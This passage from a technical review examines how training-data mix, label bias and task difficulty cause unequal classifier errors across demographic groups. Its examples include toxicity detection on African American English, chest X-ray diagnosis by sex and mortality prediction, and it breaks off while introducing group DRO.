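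Mansouri trained an older kind of model, a logistic regression on word counts with no pre-training. Mansouri gave toxic and non-toxic comments equal total weight, which, like lowering the cutoff for toxicity, makes a classifier more likely to label a comment toxic. The model did worst on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people, classifying only 44.0% correctly, compared with 60.1% of those mentioning Muslims. A large gap between identities therefore doesn't require a neural network or fine-tuning, and the weighting of the labels can change the kind of error involved.

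### LoRA and full fine-tuning on hate speech

For the language-model part of their 2024 comparison, Ding and colleagues used Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. The models are now dated, but the comparison remains a careful test of whether LoRA itself disadvantages smaller groups. The task was to detect hate speech in short texts, which were divided into four sets by whether they targeted gender, race, religion or sexuality. The sets had between 6,081 and 13,976 texts. Within the religion set, for example, they compared accuracy on texts about Buddhists, Christians and others.

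LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar overall accuracy, so a difference between groups could not simply reflect a weaker model. As before, there was no consistent pattern. On the religion texts, which method looked fairer could depend on whether the starting model was Llama-2 or Mistral. The rank of the LoRA matrices had little effect, contrary to the warning in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*.

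The image experiments in the same study suggest that the choice of pretrained model matters more than the fine-tuning method. On face photographs, LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning for some groups when Ding and colleagues used ViT-Base, but not when they used the stronger Swin-v2-Large. However, LoRA tended to produce probabilities closer to zero and one than full fine-tuning did, a sign of overconfidence. This could matter to a moderation service that automatically removes comments when the classifier's confidence is very high.

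### The same model before and after fine-tuning

Few studies from 2026 compare a recent language model before and after fine-tuning and report the results by group. The study of housing outcomes by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, is one, but its test set was small and its untuned model did no better than guessing. Most of the evidence in the rest of this section comes from BERT and related models, which are far smaller than current models.

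Some comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning because they also change the model. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compares the two methods on income, reoffending and credit data. Its main prompted model was GPT-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's service, while the fine-tuning ran on a single local graphics card. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o-mini's weights, so the fine-tuned model must have been a different one. The comparison may still help someone choosing between the two products.

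The same study shows that the choice of test set can change the measured gap. The researchers tested prompted models on two sets of 512 people from the Adult census data, one with equal numbers in each combination of sex and income and one with natural proportions. The gap in true-positive rates was about 50% larger on the natural set. The researchers take this as a sign that balanced tests make the models look fairer than they are. Sampling noise, which inflates measured gaps, probably explains part of the difference, because a natural sample of 512 would include only about 19 high-earning women, compared with 128 in the balanced one.

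Measurements before fine-tuning can also be distorted by a model's preference for particular answer words. Ding and colleagues found that models with about seven billion weights could show strong preferences of this kind whatever the question, and that reordering the options did not remove them. If an untuned model nearly always picks the same label, its error gap mostly reflects how common that label is in each group.

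*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison from that year, though on a different kind of task. Models had to answer survey questions as a typical member of some group in Singapore, such as Malays aged 55 to 64. The correct answer was the one real members of the group chose most often. Fine-tuning seven open models of up to eight billion weights with LoRA raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 62.4% on combinations of attributes that were not in the training data.

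Tan and colleagues report that the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed in accuracy but widened in the size of the errors, meaning how far the predicted answer was from the correct one on the question's scale. Both of their figures are relative. They divide the difference between two groups by the higher of the two values. Their results for 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models, show how much depends on this:

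| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best and worst group | 48.9%, 38.1% | 67.7%, 55.2% |
| Difference | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Difference divided by the best | 22% | 18% |
| Size of error, worst and best group | 0.313, 0.232 | 0.215, 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Difference divided by the worst | 26% | 33% |

In absolute terms, both findings are reversed for these groups. The accuracy gap widened by 1.7 points, and the gap in error size narrowed. Among eight combinations of ethnicity and religion, both absolute gaps narrowed. Whether fine-tuning widened disparities therefore depends on the measure. Every group gained, but the worst-served groups often gained less than others. For example, Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 groups and gained the least.

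Each of the 50 groups in the training set supplied 214 examples, one per survey question, so group imbalance in the fine-tuning data cannot explain why the models learned some groups better than others. Tan and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained models already represented some groups' values better, which made those groups easier to learn.

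## Experiments with image and medical-record classifiers

Public collections of medical images often record each patient's sex and age, so researchers can change the mix of groups in the training data and see how the classifier's errors change for each group. Much of this work uses chest X-rays, and two studies of the same two collections seem to disagree about how much the mix matters.

### Varying the share of women in chest X-rays

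In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays. They fine-tuned all the weights of DenseNet-121, an image network pre-trained on everyday photographs. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and the male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the NIH collection, which has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. They found similar results on CheXpert, a second collection, and with two other networks.

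Networks trained only on men's X-rays had lower AUCs on women than networks trained only on women's X-rays, and the reverse was true for men. With a 25/75 split, the average AUC for the minority sex was significantly lower than with a balanced split. Raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% doubled its number of images but did not significantly raise its AUC. Once a sex made up half the training data, an extra X-ray of the other sex was apparently about as useful for classifying it as another X-ray of the same sex.

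The networks must have learned features, or weights on features, that worked less well for the missing sex. A shifted cutoff can't explain these results, because moving the cutoff doesn't change the AUC.

### Comparing the sexes at each mix

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained networks on the same two collections with 0%, 50% or 100% women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH collection, the networks did better on men even when trained only on images of women. In CheXpert the pattern was reversed. Alloula and colleagues cite this study and one on organ scans as cases where results on women stayed flat or fell as their share of the training data rose.

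Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the two comparisons are separated. Larrazabal and colleagues compared one sex's AUC across training mixes, while Weng and colleagues mainly compared the two sexes at each mix. Both findings could come from the same set of results, as these invented AUCs show:

| Women in training data | AUC on women | AUC on men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
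| 100% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Each column shows that the classifier does worse on a sex that is missing from training, and that a balanced mix works as well for that sex as training on it alone. In every row, the classifier does better on men. The gap in this example ranges from 3 to 12 points depending on the training mix, but no mix removes it. Weng and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the earlier study, because the mix did affect performance, strongly for some diseases.

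### Why women's results might stay flat

That still leaves the cases where adding women to the training data did not help women. The two studies differed in several ways that could matter:

| | Larrazabal and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per patient | All | One, preferably positive for the disease |
| Disease cases | Equal numbers for women and men | Each sex's own rate |
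| Networks | One for all 14 diseases | One per disease |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Random splits | 20 | 10 |

Different disease rates in men and women are the most obvious factor that could confound the results. Suppose a training set has 8,000 images and a disease appears in 5% of men's images and 3% of women's. An all-male set would have 400 positive examples and an all-female set would have 240. Replacing men with women would give the network more women to learn from but fewer cases of the disease, and the two effects could cancel out. Larrazabal and colleagues ruled this out by equalising the number of cases.

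Using one image per patient also makes the training sets much smaller. Women are 46% of the NIH patients, and 60% of each sex went into training, so an all-female training set could have had at most about 8,500 images. A modest effect is harder to detect with fewer images and fewer splits.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter too. Both studies used the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With 8,500 images in batches of 64, 20 epochs come to about 2,700 steps, so no weight in Weng and colleagues' networks could move by much more than 0.003. Weights in the earlier study's networks could move that far in three steps. Alloula and colleagues found that group share matters more when training can change more of the network, so such small steps might make a network less sensitive to group share.

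No experiment has changed these features one at a time. Weng and colleagues reran the earlier study's sampling for three diseases, but doing so changed the number of images, the images per patient and the number of diseases per network at once.

The sex ratio barely mattered for chest X-rays in Alloula and colleagues' eleven-step test because their starting model had already been trained for the task on both sexes, whereas a network in the 2020 study was trained only on X-rays from men.

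### A gap that depends on the test images

Weng and colleagues also looked for the cause of the remaining gap. One theory is that breast tissue causes it, because the tissue can obscure parts of the lung. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue makes X-rays harder to read even for radiologists. When Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, performance dropped slightly for both sexes but the gap remained.

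They then trained pneumothorax classifiers on equal numbers of women and men from one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. So something about the NIH images or their labels produces much of the gap, and changing the training mix would not remove it.

Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, are one possibility. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifiers for both collections did worse on pneumothorax patients without a drain and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If drains are more common in one sex's images, using them as a sign of pneumothorax could create a gap between the sexes.

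### COVID-19 X-rays and organ scans

*Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022) found almost no effect of sex imbalance on COVID-19 classification, but its test was less informative. It varied the share of men among 700 COVID-19 images in steps of ten percentage points. The 700 comparison images, which showed healthy lungs, other pneumonia or both, were always half male and half female. Average accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% across all 11 mixes and three versions of the task.

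These figures combine both sexes, so a loss for one sex might not show in them. The COVID-19 images came from a Spanish hospital group and the others from an American collection, so a network could also have scored well by recognising the source. Training on a single age band had a small but more consistent effect, with accuracy highest for patients close to the training age. But the bands differed greatly in size. For telling COVID-19 from healthy lungs, the researchers had 1,496 images per label for patients in their sixties and 105 for those aged 80 or over.

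Segmentation networks, which outline an organ instead of assigning a label to the whole image, provide related evidence. *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (Čevora, Glocker and Bai, 2024), the study of organ scans mentioned earlier, tested how well networks outline abdominal organs when the training and test patients differ in age or sex. A difference in sex can affect the outlines, but results on women sometimes stayed the same or got worse as their share of the training data rose. The absence of women from a training set is therefore not enough to predict that a network will outline their organs less accurately.

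Imbalances in sex and race can also have different effects on the same task. *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022) used heart scans from 176 people for training and varied one attribute at a time in five steps. When the sex ratio changed, for example, half the people were always Black and half white. The sex ratio had no significant effect on the heart outlines the models produced, but the racial mix did.

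Segmentation scores need care when comparing groups. The usual score, the Dice coefficient, is twice the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their volumes. If a network misses a layer one millimetre thick all round a spherical organ, the score is 94.9% for a radius of 30 millimetres and 94.3% for a radius of 27. *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025) warns that equal errors therefore lower the score more for women, whose organs tend to be smaller. This distorts comparisons between the sexes but matters much less when comparing one sex's results across training mixes.

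### Cutting one sex to 5% of CelebA

In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test on the CelebA celebrity photographs. Unlike the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, which made one class rare, this one made a group rare. A pre-trained ResNet-18 had to predict whether annotators had labelled a person "attractive". The researchers trained one set of networks on the natural mix, which is 58% women, and another on data in which one sex supplied only 5% of the images, with five runs of each.

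The table gives the results with the ordinary average loss. The first three rows are differences between the sexes in percentage points. The false-positive gap is the combined figure reported by Shkabrii and colleagues minus the true-positive gap.

| | Natural mix | One sex cut to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted "attractive" | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| True-positive gap | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| False-positive gap | 38.2 | 36.9 |
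| Average precision, both sexes | 84.5% | 84.1% |

The true-positive gap widened by 5.6 points to 42 points, well beyond the variation between runs, while average precision hardly changed. About 87% of the wider gap was already present at the natural mix. Without that comparison, the full 42 points would look like a large effect of imbalance.

A likely reason for the large starting gap is that about 68% of women and 28% of men are labelled attractive, a 40-point difference. Bias amplification was therefore 12.8 points at the natural mix and 14.0 after the cut. Shkabrii and colleagues do not specify which sex they cut. If they cut men, then men labelled attractive would have fallen from about 12% of the training images to 1.4%, and the experiment would partly be testing the effect of having few examples of one combination of sex and label.

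Another of their experiments kept the groups' shares fixed and varied only how strongly sex was associated with the label. The classifier detected smiles using features from CLIP, a large pre-trained image model. As the gap between the sexes in the share labelled as smiling rose from 5 to 45 percentage points, the gap in predictions rose from 4.0 to 45.7 points. For the "attractive" label, cutting one sex's share to 5% had changed the gap in predictions by only 1.2 points. The tasks and networks differ, so the sizes of these changes aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who checked only the number of women and men would have missed the association between sex and label, which had the larger effect.

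### Predicting deaths from hospital records

In *Subpopulation-specific Machine Learning Prognosis for Underrepresented Patients with Double Prioritized Bias Correction* (2021), Afrose, Song and colleagues at Virginia Tech trained a network from scratch on 14,681 hospital records to predict which patients would die in hospital. About 71% of the patients were white and 10% were Black, and 13.5% of all patients died.

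The model's accuracy was 85% and its AUC was 0.86, but it missed 39% of the deaths. At a death rate of 13.5%, predicting that everyone would survive would be right 86.5% of the time. AUC does not depend on how common deaths are, although Afrose and colleagues argue that the many survivors inflate it too. A model can rank patients fairly well and still miss many deaths at the cutoff its developers choose.

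The model's performance also differed between groups. It caught 50% of deaths among Black patients and 83% among Hispanic patients, compared with 61% overall. These estimates are rough because some groups had only a couple of hundred patients in the validation data. At the overall death rate, a group that size would have about 27 deaths, giving a margin of error of up to 19 points.

Among patients under 30, only 9% of those predicted to die actually died, compared with 40% overall. This gap may mostly reflect a low death rate among younger patients rather than higher error rates. If about 2% of them died, the model's usual error rates would produce a figure of roughly 9%.

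In a second task, a group's share of the data predicted performance poorly. The researchers trained a network on 199,000 records of breast cancer patients to predict who would die within five years. Men and patients under 30 each made up 0.6% of the data. The network did about as well on men as on women but poorly on the young patients. It also caught 74% of deaths among Black patients and 61% among Hispanic patients, the reverse of the hospital result.

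None of these comparisons varied the groups' shares of the training data. In a further experiment, Afrose and colleagues added up to 19 copies of the records of patients in a chosen group who had died. In the version they published in 2022, this raised the share of deaths caught in under-represented groups by up to 38%. The copies gave the group more weight but also made deaths more common in the training data, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of group share either.

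### Audits of finished systems

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from an audit, which tests a finished system. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The auditors could not retrain the programs on a different mix of faces, so the results show a gap but not its cause. Some later papers do name a cause. *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation* (2022), for instance, attributes bias in commercial gender classifiers to too few darker-skinned people in the training data.

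Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the three programs in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The improvement shows that the gaps were not inevitable, but it could have come from changes to the network, the cutoff or the training data.

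Medical audits have the same limitation. Weng and colleagues describe work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that chest X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in some groups, including female and non-white patients. Other researchers responded that the groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was, and that biased labels could affect both the training and test data.

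## Gaps caused by labels and task difficulty rather than numbers

A classifier can be trained on plenty of examples from a smaller group and still perform poorly on it. The group's labels may be wrong in a consistent direction, the task may be harder or less predictable for that group, or the inputs may contain less information about the right answer. Any of these can be mistaken for an effect of imbalance when the group with the worse results is also the smaller one.

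These gaps respond differently to more data. If the labels are biased, more examples with the same bias teach the classifier to reproduce it more accurately. If the task is harder for the group but learnable, extra examples help, and the group may need more than an equal share of the training data. If the outcome is unpredictable or the inputs lack the information needed to predict it, the error levels off however many examples the developer adds.

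The cause of a gap also affects how people judge it. According to *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), when the group with better results had less training data, participants were more likely to attribute those results to an easier task and accept them.

### Toxicity labels and African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive language, and used each tweet's words to estimate its dialect. In a collection of about 25,000 tweets, the correlation between signs of AAE and the label "offensive" was 0.42.

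A neural classifier trained on that collection flagged 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in White-aligned English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

These rates don't prove that the labels were wrong. The collection began with a list of hate-speech terms, and 77% of its tweets were labeled "offensive". The classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets, which is possible with a false-positive rate of 46.3% only if at most about 12% of them were labeled non-offensive. Much of the gap could therefore come from having so few non-offensive AAE examples, as with high-scoring English learners.

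An experiment with new annotators gives more direct evidence about the labels. Without information about dialect, annotators answered "yes" in 42.5% of ratings when asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when Sap and colleagues told them the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from how annotators rated them. The experiment does not show which ratings were right, and Sap and colleagues note that some annotators may not have wanted to seem prejudiced.

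### How a classifier learns biased labels

Suppose annotators recognise every toxic comment from one group, but also mark a random fraction $f$ of its harmless comments as toxic. If a comment with certain features has a probability $\eta$ of being toxic, its probability of having a toxic label is:

$$\tilde\eta = \eta + f(1-\eta)$$

A classifier that predicts the more likely label flags the comment when $\tilde\eta$ is above one half, which means when

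$$\eta > \frac{\tfrac12 - f}{1-f}$$

With correct labels, the classifier flags comments that are more than 50% likely to be toxic. If annotators mislabel 20% of harmless comments as toxic, that threshold drops to 37.5%, and if they mislabel 40%, it drops to 16.7%. Training on more comments with the same labelling errors brings the classifier closer to the wrong threshold.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared label bias with group imbalance on seven datasets. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered. The table gives some of the true-positive gaps in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

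| Data and groups | Original data | Group removed | 20% of its positives changed | All its positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women and men | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, unmarried and married people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Chest X-rays, women and men | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin images, darker and lighter skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, other and white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
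| Reoffending, Black and white defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing 80% of the group made no significant difference in any of their eight comparisons, and removing all of it significantly widened the gap in only two. They conclude that fairness research overemphasises underrepresentation. That may be right for settings like theirs, which mostly used simple models on tables of personal records.

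Biased labels did the most harm where the other features revealed who belonged to the group. A classifier could identify the group with an AUC of at least 0.93 in the income and X-ray data, but only about 0.68 in the employment data and 0.69 in the reoffending data. When a model can't identify the group, it applies part of the bias to everyone. In the employment data, for example, the true-positive rate fell for both groups. Features that reveal the group can help when each group needs its own cutoff, but they make biased labels more damaging.

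Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether adding a group's data helps when 20% of its positive labels are wrong. In six of the eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when the group was missing from training than when it was fully represented. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs. The clearest was a 13-point difference for marital status. The results are a good reason to check labels before adding data, but weak evidence for leaving a group out.

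### Labels from language models and fluent annotators

Using a language model to label the data does not avoid the problem. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) used models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 to label seven datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false-positive rate on African American English (AAE) than on Standard American English.

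Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made GPT-4 and Llama-3 more likely to give AAE tweets a negative label, whereas it made Sap and colleagues' annotators less likely to do so. Instructions that make people more lenient may therefore have the opposite effect on a model. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer would need to test this before using one to label a large dataset.

Another option is to ask people who know the dialect. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of AAE, they used labels only from three African American annotators fluent in the dialect. By those labels, SpanEmo, a popular classifier built on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the tweets with many AAE features that were not angry. For tweets with few or none, the rate was 25%. GPT-4o-mini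 made this mistake less often, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high on the AAE tweets. (SpanEmo's high rates may partly reflect the cutoff, since the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of just 0.05.)

The fluent annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 with one another on anger, compared with 0.50 among the other annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that anger in these tweets was not simply hard to judge. On joy, anger and disgust, the better-performing models agreed more with the other annotators than with the fluent ones. Profanity that can be friendly or neutral in AAE also had a stronger effect on the labels given by those annotators and the models.

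The comparison between dialects is weak because annotators from both groups labelled the tweets that had few AAE features, so the annotators changed along with the dialect. Dorn and colleagues also did not retrain a classifier on the fluent annotators' labels. Their results therefore show that models make more errors when judged by those labels, but not that biased training labels caused the errors.

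### How test labels can hide or invent a gap

Suppose a test set has 1,000 AAE comments, of which 100 are toxic and 900 are harmless, but annotators wrongly mark 180 of the harmless ones as toxic. The labels for a second group are all correct, and two classifiers both get every comment from that group right. On the AAE comments, one classifier reproduces the annotators' labels exactly, while the other is always correct:

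| | Error gap by the annotators' labels | True error gap |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that copies the annotators | 0 points | 18 points |
| Classifier that is always correct | 18 points | 0 points |

Testing against the biased labels hides the real error gap of a classifier that copies the annotators. It also makes the correct classifier appear to have a gap, because it would seem to find only 100 of the 280 comments labelled toxic, or 36%. Training and test data usually come from the same labelling process, so a developer who picks the model with the best test accuracy would pick the one that copies the annotators.

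Accuracy was also misleading in Sap and colleagues' experiment. The classifier seemed to do better on AAE, with 94.3% accuracy, against 87.5% on White-aligned English. The false-positive rate showed a problem, but only among tweets that annotators had recognised as harmless.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had few labelled AAE tweets for testing, so they treated every tweet in a large unlabelled collection as harmless and counted every flagged tweet as a false positive. This avoids relying on annotators, but it counts correct detections as errors. If 3% of the tweets were toxic and the classifier caught them all, those tweets would add 3 percentage points to the measured false positive rate. Comparing dialects this way also requires assuming that toxic tweets are equally common in each.

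### When the task is harder for one group

In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025), Claucich, Hooker and colleagues varied both task difficulty and each group's share of the data. They created artificial data for two groups, called male and female, and made the task harder for the female group by flipping up to half of its labels at random. With no flipped labels, the best mix was 50/50. As they flipped more labels, the best mix contained more female examples, and the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy.

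Extra data helps here because the labeling errors are random rather than one-sided. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the more common label for each kind of example is the right one, and a classifier can identify it more reliably from a larger sample. More data would not remove prediction errors caused by unpredictable outcomes, the noise described earlier.

Real images gave similar results. Claucich and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, using a dataset with equal numbers of each combination of sex and hair colour. When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the network did worse on men. Training on 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. For detecting lung opacity in chest X-rays, the best mix was 60% women, although the difference between the sexes was already small at 50/50.

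Equal numbers are therefore not always the best target, but these experiments don't show why one group was harder. Claucich and colleagues defined the harder group as the one with lower accuracy after balanced training. Biased labels would produce the same pattern, and so could greater variation among one group's images. Claucich and colleagues suggest measuring difficulty directly by how much several expert annotators disagree.

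*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that making groups' results nearly equal requires giving up at least a certain amount of overall accuracy, which depends on how hard the task is for a given group. For example, if one group's error rate can't go below 20% and the other's can reach 5%, the two rates can be exactly equal only if both are at least 20%.

### Less informative inputs

In the earlier example where English learners' good and weak answers were harder to tell apart, their error rate was 30.9% regardless of the mix or amount of training data. A second, independent measurement of each answer that is as informative as the first would lower that rate to 24.0%.

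Depression detection may be a real example of such a gap. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained logistic regression models to predict from tweets which users had reported a diagnosis of depression. They sampled equal numbers of users from each group and gradually enlarged the training set. Even with equal numbers, error rates were higher for people of colour than for white users. Results for people of colour kept improving after all of them were in the training set and only other users were being added, so some of what the models learned applied across groups.

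They then balanced a larger dataset of 2,800 users and measured performance with F1. This score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged users who had reported a diagnosis with the share of all users with a reported diagnosis whom the model flagged.

| | Original mix | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
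| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The gap shrank mainly because results worsened for the other three groups. Matching the groups' shares to national estimates of depression instead raised F1 for men of colour to about 0.55, so the original mix of groups explains part of the gap.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that a common sign of depression was less useful for some groups. Earlier research had linked depression to more frequent use of words such as "I" and "we". In the smaller dataset, people of colour who had reported a diagnosis used these words no more often than those who hadn't. The same was true of men of colour in the larger dataset. More tweets would not make this feature informative for these groups, although other features might be.

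Biased labels could also explain these findings. Some users without a reported diagnosis may have had undiagnosed depression, and Aguirre and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people are less likely to receive treatment. If more users of colour were mislabelled this way, errors would be higher and the pronoun difference would be weaker. The researchers also inferred race from the tweets, using a classifier that was about 82% accurate.

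### Changing the dialect but not the label

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by using grammatical rules to rewrite texts from nine disinformation datasets in 50 English dialects. They kept the topic and the true-or-false label the same, so biased labels and differences in topic can't explain a change in performance.

Most models fine-tuned only on Standard American English lost 1.4% to 3.6% in F1 on human-written texts when those texts were rewritten in dialect. Results on AI-generated texts were stable or better. The losses were modest, but F1 does not show which kind of error increased. On human-written texts, the models missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. Models trained only on dialect texts instead wrongly flagged more true content in 43 dialects.

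Fine-tuned models did much better than zero-shot models, which received only instructions. Fine-tuned BERT-Large had an F1 of 96.6% on human-written dialect texts. The best zero-shot model, Mistral-7B, reached 78.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 67.2%. Some zero-shot models also declined to answer in most cases. None of the zero-shot models had more than eight billion weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well today's much larger models would do.

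Training on dialect texts had mixed results:

| | Standard English only | Dialects only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.3% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| BERT-Large | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| BiGRU, an older network | 96.1% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| dEFEND, an older network | 94.8% | 88.6% | 87.5% |

Exposure to dialects could fix RoBERTa's problem, but the older networks did worse, so adding varied text is not a safe remedy for every model. Lucas and colleagues consider their measured losses a lower bound, because real dialect writing also differs in vocabulary and conventions. But the rules may create sentences that no speaker would write, such as one containing "democracys are", which could make the losses larger than they would be on real text.

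### Experiments that separate the causes

A developer can test a gap by changing the numbers and the labels separately. With correct test labels, the likely results are:

| Cause of the gap | Equal numbers from each group | Many more examples from the smaller group | Corrected training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Gap closes | Error falls to the other group's level | Little change |
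| Biased labels | Gap remains | Error levels off too high, or rises | Gap narrows |
| Harder but learnable task | Gap remains | Error falls more slowly | Little change |
| Unpredictable outcomes or uninformative inputs | Gap remains | Error levels off too high | Little change |

The equal-numbers test should match the size of every cell, not just the group totals. A gap that remains after this test can also come from using a single decision boundary for two groups, as in the first cutoff example.

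To test the labels, the developer would have fluent annotators relabel the same texts without seeing the original labels, then train one classifier on each set of labels. The developer would need to test both classifiers on new texts labelled by fluent annotators, because a classifier tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on could score well by repeating their errors. Neither Sap and colleagues nor Dorn and colleagues ran this full experiment. Ceccon and colleagues came closest, but they introduced the label errors themselves, so their results show the effects label bias can have, not how much of it real datasets contain.

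Plotting each group's error against its own number of training examples shows how much of the gap more data might remove. Suppose the smaller group's error rate is 28% with 100 examples, 22% with 200, 19% with 400 and 17.5% with 800. Each doubling lowers the error by half as much as the one before, so the curve appears to level off at about 16%. If the larger group's curve levels off at 10%, a gap of about six points would remain even with much more data.

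The plot doesn't show what causes those six points. The plot also depends on the test labels. With the labels in the example of 1,000 AAE comments, even a perfect classifier would appear to have an 18% error rate.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a check that needs no corrected labels. It compares how well a classifier separates positives from negatives within each group and across the groups. But a harder task or less informative inputs would also make a group's positives and negatives harder to separate. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data that reflects real differences between groups. Settling the question takes evidence from outside the dataset, such as a fluent reader's judgment of a comment or a clinical interview that confirms or rules out depression.

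## What rebalancing, reweighting and separate thresholds achieve

If a gap comes from the make-up of the training data, a developer can change the mix of examples, change how much each example counts, retrain part of the network, or keep the classifier and change its cutoffs. Most of these remedies require knowing who belongs to which group, and none is certain to help the smaller group.

### Balancing labels, groups or cells

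Take the earlier training set of 1,000 science answers, which included ten high-scoring answers by English learners. A developer who balances it by dropping answers at random has three options:

| | Other pupils, high | Other pupils, low | English learners, high | English learners, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 450 | 450 | 10 | 90 |
| Equal labels | 450 | 383 | 10 | 77 |
| Equal groups | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
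| Equal cells | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Equalising the labels changes little because they were already nearly even. Equalising the groups gives English learners half of the data, but low marks still outnumber high ones nine to one among their answers, so a scorer can still use learner English to predict a low mark. Equalising every combination of group and label removes that correlation but leaves only 40 answers to learn from.

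Repeating answers from the small cells avoids throwing data away. To match the cells of 450, each good answer by an English learner would have to appear 45 times. Reweighting has the same effect on average without making copies. It gives every cell an equal say in the loss:

$$L_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} L_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{n}{4\,n_{c(i)}}\,\ell_i$$

Here $L_c$ is the average loss in cell $c$, and $n_{c(i)}$ is the size of the cell containing example $i$. Each good answer by an English learner gets a weight of 25, and each answer by another pupil 0.56. Neither method adds information about how English learners write good answers, and neither did the repeated answers in the BRIDGE experiments.

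Equal weights can help when two groups share one decision boundary but would do best with different ones. In the earlier cutoff example with a 90/10 split, equal weights would move the best shared cutoff back from −0.08 to −0.5, which lowers English learners' error rate by six points and raises other pupils' by about three.

### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Fixed weights don't respond to how well the classifier is doing on each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training so as to minimise the loss of whichever group is worst off:

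$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

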